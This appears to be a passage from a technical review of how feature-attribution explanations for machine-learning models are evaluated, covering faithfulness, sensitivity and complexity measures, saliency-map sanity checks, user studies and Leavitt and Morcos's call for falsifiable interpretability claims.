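faithfulness = correlation between Σ φᵢ (over i in S) and f(x) − f(x with S at baseline)

An explanation is faithful if resetting the features with the highest scores to a baseline lowers the output most. For the model 2x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, resetting one feature at a time lowers the output by 2, 5 and 1. The scores (2, 5, 1) match these drops exactly, so their faithfulness is 1.

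The scores (−1, 2, −2) do too, although they wrongly imply that the first and third features lowered the output. Each score is 3 too low, but because all the sets have the same size, this shifts every sum by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Infidelity, which Yeh's team introduced in the same paper, would reveal the error because it compares the predicted change with the actual one.

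Complexity is the entropy of the scores after converting them to shares of the total:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|)

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

An explanation does well on complexity if it concentrates on a few features, whether or not they are the right ones. Complexity is 0 if one feature has the whole score and ln n if all n features have equal scores. Raising e to the power of the complexity gives an effective number of features, so a complexity of 2.33 is like an equal split among about ten features.

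### The most stable method was never the most faithful

Bhatt and colleagues trained neural networks on three tabular datasets: Adult (census income), Iris (flower measurements) and MIMIC (hospital records, used to predict sepsis). Two of the six methods, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, estimate Shapley values by querying the model on altered inputs. The other four use gradients or similar signals from inside the network. The first table gives maximum and average sensitivity, where lower is better.

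| Method | Adult (r = 2) | Iris (r = 0.2) | MIMIC (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.310 / 0.287 | **0.006 / 0.005** |
| Shapley sampling | 0.191 / 0.168 | 0.477 / 0.345 | 0.083 / 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.060 / 0.050 | **0.068 / 0.066** | 0.028 / 0.028 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 / 0.071 | 0.298 / 0.279 | 0.077 / 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | **0.019 / 0.017** | 0.495 / 0.462 | 0.019 / 0.015 |
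| DeepLIFT | 0.074 / 0.074 | 0.850 / 0.820 | 0.135 / 0.111 |

The most stable method differed from dataset to dataset. Integrated gradients were the most stable on Adult but had the second-highest sensitivity on Iris, where the plain gradient was the most stable.

The second table gives faithfulness, where higher is better. The first number in each cell comes from resetting features to zero, and the second from resetting them to their average in the data.

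| Method | Adult, sets of 2 | Iris, sets of 2 | MIMIC, sets of 10 | MIMIC, sets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | **0.62 / 0.60** | **0.67 / 0.68** | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.59 / **0.58** | 0.38 / 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.28 / **0.63** |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.43 |
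| Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.51 | **0.68** / 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.48 | **0.84** / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.45 |

No method was both the most stable and the most faithful on any dataset. On Iris, the gradient was the most stable method and the least faithful. On MIMIC, KernelSHAP was the most stable and, for sets of ten, the least faithful, while DeepLIFT was the least stable and, with a zero baseline, the most faithful.

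Faithfulness also depended heavily on the test. For sets of 20 on MIMIC, the gradient ranked last with a zero baseline and first with an average baseline. Someone could therefore justify either recommending the gradient or ruling it out by choosing the baseline.

The sensitivity figures are also hard to interpret. Bhatt's team reports that sensitivity fell as the radius grew, but the maximum for a single input cannot fall, because a larger neighbourhood contains every record in the smaller one. The fall must have another cause, perhaps that different inputs had neighbours at different radii, which also makes the values hard to compare across experiments. KernelSHAP's maximum sensitivity on Adult is 0.060 at a radius of 2 in the table above, but 0.68 at a radius of 1 in a later table from the same paper. The team may have rescaled the explanations in only one of the experiments.

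### Are sampling methods more stable or less?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods which only query the model are less stable than gradient-based ones. Bhatt and colleagues state the opposite, that methods like SHAP are less sensitive than gradient-based ones, and cite Ghorbani and colleagues. That citation is weak support because Ghorbani's team didn't test sampling methods such as SHAP. They attacked the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and ran a smaller experiment on Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation.

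The new results are also inconclusive. KernelSHAP was less sensitive than the gradient on MIMIC, about equally sensitive on Adult, and more than four times as sensitive on Iris. Shapley sampling was more sensitive than the gradient on all three datasets.

Both conclusions could still be right for the measure they are based on. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that sampling noise moves one method's scores by 0.02 between runs, and that the scores otherwise barely depend on the input. Suppose also that a second method has no noise, and its scores change steadily by 0.1 for each unit of distance between inputs.

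| Distance between inputs | Measure | Noisy method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | change in scores ÷ distance | 20 | 0.1 |
| 2 | change in scores | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The exact method looks 200 times as stable in the first row and a tenth as stable in the second. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mostly searched for the worst ratio very close to each input, which exaggerates noise. Bhatt's team compared real records that could be much farther apart, so a little noise mattered less and gradual changes in the scores mattered more.

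The models differed too. Most of the earlier study's tabular tests used random forests, whose output jumps, while Bhatt's team used neural networks throughout.

Using real records avoids querying the model about patients who could not exist. But two patients who differ noticeably may need different explanations even if the model predicts sepsis for both, so zero sensitivity is not the right target at a large radius.

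### Mixing several explanations

The simplest combination of two explanations is a weighted average, wφ₁ + (1 − w)φ₂, with w between 0 and 1. Bhatt and colleagues prove that

average sensitivity of the mixture ≤ w × (sensitivity of φ₁) + (1 − w) × (sensitivity of φ₂)

They conclude from this that the mixture is at most as sensitive as any of the explanations alone, but the inequality doesn't support that. It limits the mixture's sensitivity to at most the weighted average of the two sensitivities, which exceeds the smaller one unless they are equal. On Iris, an equal mixture of the gradient (0.066) and DeepLIFT (0.820) could have an average sensitivity of up to 0.443, nearly seven times the gradient's.

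They then argue that the best weight is always 0 or 1, so the best mixture is the more stable method alone. This holds for the upper bound on sensitivity, but the sensitivity itself can be lower at a weight in between. If one method's scores change by (0.1, −0.1) between two neighbours and the other's by (−0.1, 0.1), an equal mixture doesn't change. So a mixture can be more stable than either method, or less stable than the better one, depending on whether their changes cancel.

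To combine more than two explanations, Bhatt and colleagues consider the mean of each feature's scores, the median, and voting rules that merge rankings. They prove that the mean is no farther from the "optimal explanation" than the individual explanations are on average, and conclude that aggregating does better than using one explanation alone. Again, this compares the mean with the average method, not the best one. If the optimal scores were (1, 0) and three methods returned (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the mean would be about (0.33, 0.67), and the user would have done better to use the first method alone.

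The proof also assumes that an optimal explanation exists. In the earlier drug example, the gradient of −2 and the integrated gradients score of +3 were correct answers to different questions, and their mean, 0.5, is not a correct answer to either. Bhatt's team rescaled all explanations to length 1 before combining them, which would change these scores to −1 and 1 and their mean to 0.

#### Keeping the mixture simple

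Averaging can also make an explanation more complex. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which each use a single feature and so have a complexity of 0. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has a complexity of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the highest possible for two features.

The team proposes two procedures to avoid this. One starts from each explanation and moves one feature's score at a time towards the mean, as long as complexity keeps falling. It also moves from the mean towards each explanation, and returns the simplest point reached in either direction. The other procedure finds the least complex mixture of every pair of explanations, then repeats this with the results. Both always return an explanation at least as simple as the simplest one they started with. In the example, though, (−1, 0) and (0, 1) are already as simple as possible, so a procedure that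 only accepts lower complexity has to return one of them and drop the other.

The published test uses a single image of the digit 4. The simplest individual explanation, from DeepLIFT, had a complexity of 3.688. The first procedure lowered this to 3.575 and the second to 3.208. The second procedure thus reduced the effective number of pixels from about 40 to 25.

The drop to 3.208 in the second result is a little worrying, because it suggests that the procedure removed pixels on which the methods contradicted each other, and a reader of the final heatmap would not know that they had. Entropy is concave, so mixing two sets of shares never produces a lower entropy than both. A mixture of two explanations can therefore be simpler than both only if some scores have opposite signs and cancel, as when (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) average to (0.5, 0).

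### Explaining a patient by her neighbours

To lower sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues average over people instead of methods. Their Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA) finds the k records nearest to the person in question, computes each one's SHAP scores, and averages these with more weight on the closer records:

φ_AVA(x) = Σ [ φ_SHAP(z) / ρ(x, z) ] / Σ [ 1 / ρ(x, z) ]

where both sums run over the k nearest records and ρ is the distance between inputs. The team compares this to a doctor who draws on her memory of similar patients.

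Suppose a patient's nearest record is at distance 1, with scores of 0.4 for temperature and 0.1 for heart rate, and the next nearest is at distance 3, with scores of 0 and 0.3. The records' weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so AVA gives the patient scores of 0.30 for temperature and 0.15 for heart rate.

Bhatt's team compared AVA with SHAP on the same three datasets, this time with radii of 1, 0.3 and 10.

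| Measure | Adult, SHAP → AVA | Iris, SHAP → AVA | MIMIC, SHAP → AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.68 → 0.52 | 1.20 → 1.18 | 0.83 → 0.72 |
| Complexity | 1.94 → 1.93 | 1.36 → 1.24 | 2.33 → 2.61 |

Average sensitivity fell by at least a third, and in some cases by half or more. Maximum sensitivity fell less, and on Iris the difference is tiny compared with the reported spread of about 0.3. On MIMIC, complexity rose, and the effective number of features increased from about 10 to 14. This makes sense if similar patients have different main risk factors, because the average then includes all of them.

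The table has no row for faithfulness, although the team had measured it for SHAP and five other methods. This is a serious omission, because AVA is meant to explain the model's output for the patient but never uses that output. Nor does it require her neighbours to have the same prediction as she does. Her scores of 0.30 and 0.15 add up to 0.45, the weighted average of her neighbours' totals. If the model gave her a much higher risk than either neighbour, perhaps because of an unusual blood test, her AVA scores would stay the same.

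Bhatt and colleagues prove that AVA's scores are Shapley values, using the fact that a weighted sum of Shapley values is the Shapley value of the same weighted sum of games. But the game here is the average of the neighbours' games, so the scores are not necessarily a fair division of this patient's prediction.

AVA lacks another property of SHAP, consistency, which Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) treat as part of faithfulness in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They call a method consistent if inputs with identical explanations also get identical predictions. SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory because its scores always add up to the output minus a fixed constant. With k = 1, however, two patients with the same nearest record get identical AVA scores even if the model predicts sepsis for only one of them.

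AVA is not necessarily more stable than SHAP. Bhatt and colleagues infer that it is from their result about mixtures, but that result applies to fixed weights, while AVA's weights and neighbours depend on the patient. With only one neighbour (k = 1), a tiny change in a patient midway between two records can switch her nearest neighbour and replace her whole explanation. A larger k makes these jumps smaller. Weighting the entire dataset equally would remove them, but every patient would then get the same explanation.

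### Does stability cost faithfulness?

A constant explanation is perfectly stable. If it always gave age a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0, it would also have the lowest possible complexity, but users would learn nothing about the model from it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* makes this point about sensitivity, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties researchers want explanations to have, warns that faithfulness can fall when sensitivity falls.

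It doesn't have to, at least for moderate changes. Yeh and colleagues studied smoothing, which generalises SmoothGrad to any weighted average of the explanations at nearby points. They proved that the smoothed explanation's maximum sensitivity is at most the average of the original sensitivities nearby. For infidelity, they proved that

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity before smoothing

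C₁ is small if the model's behaviour varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's errors do. C₂ is at most 1, and is smaller if errors at different points have opposite signs and cancel. Smoothing is sure to help if the fraction is below 1. The theorem as printed allows C₁ to be as high as 1/√2, but the bound makes sense only if C₁ is below 1/4, because the denominator is zero or negative at higher values and at 1/4 itself.

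The function max(x₁, x₂) shows both outcomes. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0), and averaging it over a wide enough neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a tester lowers a randomly chosen feature and compares the actual change in output with the change the scores predict.

| Amount by which the tester lowers the feature | Infidelity of (1, 0) | Infidelity of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
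| 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.0021 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.00000025 |

For the larger change, smoothing halves the infidelity. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the output only from 1.00 to 0.99, because x₂ becomes the larger feature, and the gradient does not reflect this. For the smaller change, the gradient is exact and smoothing only adds error. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the trade-off is between describing the model at one point and describing it on average over a neighbourhood. Which of these a user wants largely determines how much smoothing to apply.

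Yeh's team also found improvements in practice. On MNIST digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, where the team multiplied the gradient by the input, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. An explanation the team designed to minimise infidelity on ImageNet had by far the lowest infidelity in the same table, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33. Modest smoothing therefore often improves both measures, but the most faithful explanation can still be the least stable.

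Lower infidelity did not always make an explanation more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption next to it. They asked 16 people to work out from explanations whether a classifier used the picture or the caption. People were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, even though smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation that minimised infidelity for hiding one half of the image. Because that explanation measured exactly what the participants had to find out, its success supports choosing a test that fits the question more than it supports infidelity in general.

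### What organisations used attributions for

In a companion study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so worked at about 20 companies, universities and non-profits, and described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidelines for AI, so the sample probably leans towards places that already took explanations seriously.

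Feature attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values the most common kind of attribution. The main users were engineers who wanted to check a model before launch. The people affected by the decisions rarely saw an explanation. The study lists six examples of attributions in use:

| Model's task | Who used the explanation | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|
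| Loan repayment | loan officers | completeness |
| Insurance risk | risk analysts | completeness |
| Malicious reviews | content moderators | completeness |
| Cash distribution | engineers | sensitivity |
| Smile detection | engineers | faithfulness |
| Sentiment of posts | quality-assurance engineers | a distance (the ℓ₂ norm) |

In all three examples where people outside engineering received the explanations, the test was completeness. In the pay example, scores as different as (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0) all passed that test, so a loan officer could get a different main reason on every run even if every run passed.

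One company that explained credit models compared SHAP with LIME and found that LIME's explanations were often unexpected and counterintuitive. Bhatt and colleagues connect this with LIME's sampling noise and its dependence on settings. That may be the cause, but an unexpected explanation can also be accurate, if the model has learned something odd. The company's risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that a model used the same features a person would, so they had a reason to prefer whichever method agreed with them.

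Many organisations treated domain experts' judgement as the ground truth for explanations, and some had experts review an explanation before anyone else saw it. Expert review can expose a bad model. At a company that detected drivers' facial expressions, heatmaps showed that a model trained to recognise raised cheeks was looking at the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But experts can only recognise what they already believe, and they can't tell from one plausible heatmap whether a second run or another method would produce the same one.

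Interviewees also worried about correlated features. One data scientist asked how to attribute importance when one feature affects another, a situation in which retrained models later turned out to disagree. Several organisations wanted causal explanations, which attribution methods don't provide, and three raised the risk that explanations could leak private data or details of the model. The company with the driver videos could inspect heatmaps one video at a time but found no meaningful way to summarise them over 100 million frames.

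The study recommends that organisations first identify who will use an explanation, ask them what they need, and establish how they will use it. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day workshop in which academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers considered users outside the organisation, a neglected group. An engineer who sees a strange attribution can rerun it, try another method or query the model directly, but a customer can't. The credit company's explanations, for example, would have shown a customer that her age accounted for 55% of a decision, and she would have had no way to check that figure.

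## Leavitt and Morcos: the case for testable interpretability claims

Many of the organisations that Bhatt's team interviewed judged an explanation by whether an expert found it sensible. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who both worked at Facebook AI Research, say that researchers were often no stricter. Interpretability research tries to understand how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and feature attribution is one branch of it. Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field relied too much on intuition and that persuasive pictures had taken the place of tests. Their paper reports no new experiment, but it describes the obstacles to better research, illustrates them with two case studies, and recommends hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

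### Pictures in place of tests

Leavitt and Morcos open with the bell curve, which people wrongly expect to behave in high dimensions much as it does in one or two. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre, and in two, the curve becomes a hill with its peak in the middle. But a point made of 10,000 independent standard normal values almost always lies between 98 and 102 units from the centre, so such points form a thin shell, like a soap bubble. Neural networks also have very many dimensions, so Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to check each intuition they carry over from simpler cases.

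Leavitt and Morcos think the main obstacle in interpretability research is a lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that an observation could contradict. A researcher who finds a heatmap convincing often hasn't specified what it would look like if the method had failed, so no heatmap can count against the method.

Four other problems make this worse. A vivid picture gives people a sense of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Researchers use methods without checking that these measure anything important to the network's behaviour. Many look at heatmaps without quantifying their results, and since nobody can inspect one for every image, model and setting, they pick a few and may see in them what they expected. Leavitt and Morcos compare this to a Rorschach test. Finally, researchers rarely run controlled experiments to test whether explanations meant for people help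 them.

Leavitt and Morcos draw on several earlier critiques in their case against saliency maps, including Kindermans and colleagues' work on input invariance. One of their criticisms goes too far by extending implementation invariance from networks with equal outputs on all possible inputs to any two networks that behave identically across a dataset. By that standard, the earlier models would have to receive the same attribution even though they relied on different thermometers.

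### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) looked for saliency maps that stay the same when they should change, the opposite of the fault described in critiques of instability. Leavitt and Morcos regard this work as perhaps the most important evidence in their case.

Adebayo's team first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing the network had learned remained. In a variant, they randomized only one layer. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are gone.

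They also trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The labels were now unrelated to the images, so the network could only memorise them. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The team ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the smaller networks. They compared maps by the rank correlation between pixel scores, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For ImageNet, they added two measures of visual similarity. The structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the other compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared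 real maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | object still visible, signs scrambled | object still visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | map stays almost the same | map changes but still highlights most of the digit |

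Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to add detail. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those for a copy of the network with random weights.

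For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the measure of similarity affects whether randomizing the network's weights appears to change the explanation. If an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) and the trained network's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −4), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 2, −4). If randomizing the weights changes the gradient to (−2, 5, −3, 1), the scores become (0, 0, −3, 1). Both nonzero scores have changed sign, but a heatmap of absolute values still highlights the same two white pixels. In the experiments, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the team randomized the top layers. The correlation of absolute values and both measures of visual similarity stayed high, so a person looking at the heatmaps could easily have missed the change.

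Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. For Inception v3, the structural similarity of Grad-CAM's maps to the original stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed, perhaps because Grad-CAM's maps are so coarse.

#### Why a random network can outline an object

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo's team traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network multiplies the pixels in a small patch by a set of weights called a filter, which is the same across the whole image, and passes on the sum if it is positive.

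Suppose a row of pixels has brightness (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2), and someone picks the filter (1, −2, 0.8) at random. On three pixels of equal brightness, the total is negative, so the neuron is off. At the step in brightness, the totals are

patch (1, 1, 2): 1 − 2 + 1.6 = 0.6, so the neuron is on

patch (1, 2, 2): 1 − 4 + 1.6 = −1.4, so the neuron is off

If the network's output is the sum of its neurons, its gradient is (0, 1, −2, 0.8, 0, 0), which is nonzero only around the edge, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a single layer with two-dimensional filters and suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks.

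People also notice edges, so a map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". Leavitt and Morcos say these methods gave researchers the answer they wanted, whether or not it was true.

### Does the outcome depend on the task?

A map can stay the same after randomization for two reasons. The method may not depend on the network, or the correct map may be similar for the trained and randomized networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original experiments could not distinguish these cases. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network might also respond mainly to the digit, in which case a correct map would highlight it for both networks. ImageNet photographs raise a similar problem because they often show a single object in the centre.

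In the terms of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose measuring the network's effect on the map separately for each task and then averaging:

effect for image x = Σ P(t | x) × [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ]

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original tests covered only ordinary tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld added some in which the correct map for a trained network should look different from a random network's.

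In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also placed two small ImageNet pictures together and made one the correct label, such as the espresso in a pair showing an espresso and a baboon. The networks for digits and shapes were 99% accurate, and the one for picture pairs was about 77% accurate.

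Guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks on all these tasks. In the espresso and baboon task, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld's results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't fully justify its behaviour on the original tasks. The gradient measures exactly how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and it changed a lot when Adebayo's team randomized Inception v3, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The map therefore can't have been showing that sensitivity. Yona and Greenfeld also tested only two methods, did not repeat the label test, and presented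 their results as example images rather than similarity scores.

They still accept that a method for debugging a model has to depend on the model. They worry that the test may be too weak to separate useful methods from useless ones. Random noise, for example, would pass because it changes every time.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, concluded that integrated gradients had kept the outline of the object because the method multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, which contains the picture itself. Without this multiplication, the maps for Inception looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was about half as high.

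The result was different for text. When the team randomized the weights of BERT, a language model they had used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, integrated gradients changed greatly with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the team added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores tended to cancel, which probably removed any trace of the input. The averages come from only ten examples, but they are a reason not to assume that conclusions about image heatmaps apply to text.

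Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, though leaving it out gives up completeness. In the pay example, the scores with a zero baseline would drop from (3, 3) to (1.5, 1), which don't add up to the six dollars earned.

### Do saliency maps help people predict a model?

If a map shows why a network made a decision, people who see such maps should get better at predicting what the network will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies that tested this.

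In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?" Online workers predicted either whether the network would be right or which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. Each person practised on 50 photographs and was then tested on another 50. Some saw the network's actual result after every practice question, and others got no feedback.

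| What people predicted | Simple rule | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 58.3% (always "right") | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| The exact answer | 31.4% (most common answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Feedback helped a lot. The researchers then added one of three explanations: the network's confidence in its top five answers, a Grad-CAM map, or attention maps, which show how heavily the network weights each part of the image and each word. None of them significantly improved on feedback alone, and some groups did slightly worse. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

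Each combination of task and explanation had only 14 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A later version, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), reported on 280 workers and added groups who saw explanations without feedback. The explanations again made no significant difference.

The later paper also describes small neural networks trained to predict when the question-answering network would fail. A network given the question and ordinary image features was right 65% of the time, and one given the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73% of the time. The maps therefore seem to have contained useful information that people failed to use. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that saliency maps may fail to help people because the maps are unrelated to the model, but this result suggests another explanation,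 at least for Grad-CAM. However, the small networks had a big advantage, since they learned from about 81,000 examples and each person practised on 50.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of a network's results. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 photographs, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14.

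The researchers deliberately included many of the network's errors, so it was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs. Someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57.1%, more than the group without maps. Participants tended to overestimate the network. Their predictions were right 79.4% of the time when it had correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it had reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had missed one. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%. These would fit the group with maps, and the lower figures fit the average over all participants, but Alqaraawi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

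The maps did change what people paid attention to. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they thought mattered to the network were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who saw no maps. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a network can also depend on brightness or contrast, which no single region of a heatmap shows.

Both studies are good evidence that a plausible map doesn't give people a general understanding of a network. The test was demanding, though, because participants had to apply what they learned from some images to others, and an attribution describes only one prediction. Yeh and colleagues' participants did much better with an explanation designed for the question they had to answer.

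### From neurons to stronger hypotheses

The second case study concerns single neurons. Researchers had generated images that activate a neuron most strongly, or found neurons that respond selectively to one class of input, and often took these as clues to how the whole network works. Such images can mislead, because the image generated for a neuron that responds to random static may be a plain grey square. Selective neurons can also matter less than they seem to. When other researchers disabled a neuron known for tracking the sentiment of a text, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and found that the networks largely didn't need selectivity and sometimes performed better with less of it. The evidence is mixed, however, because another study of language networks found that disabling the more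 selective neurons did more damage.

Leavitt and Morcos use feature-selective neurons to show how to strengthen a hypothesis in three steps. They start with the claim that these neurons are the foundation of a network's function, which they call very weak because "foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it. A weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers will find selective neurons. This prediction could be false, but even if it is true, the neurons might exist by chance or without affecting anything.

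The average version adds a causal experiment. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy. The strong version predicts how large the effect will be and on which inputs, and it adds a competing hypothesis. For example, disabling neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead represents curves by a pattern across many neurons, removing that pattern should lower accuracy more than disabling single neurons does.

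The last step is an improvement, but it achieves less than Leavitt and Morcos claim. They write that the two experiments separate whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient. But both experiments only remove something from a trained network, and Leavitt and Morcos explain earlier in the paper that disabling single neurons can't show whether selectivity is sufficient or whether a network had to learn it.

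### An illustration: "the model looks at the lesion"

The same steps apply to a saliency map. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's network estimates the probability of cancer from a scan, and its developer presents a heatmap that is brightest over the lesion.

| Strength | Claim | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The model looks at the lesion. | "Looks at" doesn't specify any observation that would contradict it. |
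| Weak | If the model uses the lesion, some heatmaps will be brightest there. | An edge detector might highlight the lesion too. |
| Average | If the model needs the lesion, covering it will lower the predicted probability. | Covering any part of the scan might lower it. |
| Strong | On 200 new scans, replacing the lesion with healthy-looking tissue will lower the probability by at least 0.20 more, on average, than replacing an equally large area elsewhere. If the model relies on text printed in the corner of the scan, removing the text will have the larger effect. | The edited scans may still be off-data inputs. |

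Suppose the average probability is 0.90 for the original scans, 0.84 without the lesion and 0.86 without the other area. Removing the lesion lowers the probability by only 0.02 more than removing the other area does, so the prediction has failed. If the probability falls to 0.35 without the text, the rival explanation looks much better.

The developer should choose the 0.20 threshold before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of the internal workings of small language models, argues for fixing numerical thresholds in advance so that researchers can't quietly replace a claim that misses its threshold with a weaker one.

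This hypothesis came from the heatmap, but the test doesn't use the heatmap. To test the heatmap too, the developer could predict that scans whose heatmaps place a larger share of the score on the lesion will show a larger drop when the lesion is replaced. She could also require this relationship to be stronger than it is with heatmaps from a copy of the network with random weights. The heatmap prediction could fail even if the original one succeeded. The model would then depend on the lesion, but the heatmap would be a poor guide to how much.

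### What is new, and does exploration need hypotheses?

Leavitt and Morcos present their advice as good practices, not as a discovery. The principle of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and the tests come from the studies they cite. They also acknowledge earlier calls for rigour by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who focused more on defining interpretability and its aims. Their own contribution is to argue that two lines of research went wrong for the same reasons, and to show how to improve a vague hypothesis.

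The paper's claim that interpretability research relied too much on intuition is plausible, but the paper supports it with selected examples. It doesn't count how many studies lacked a falsifiable hypothesis, or compare how well studies with and without one held up. By the paper's own standards, the claim could have used some quantification.

Falsifiability also doesn't resolve every dispute about attributions, because two scores can be correct answers to different questions, as in the drug example. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes claims that mathematics can refute, such as that a method has a certain symmetry, from claims that require an experiment on models or people. The claim that a method satisfies completeness is of the first kind, and proving it doesn't show whether the scores help a loan officer.

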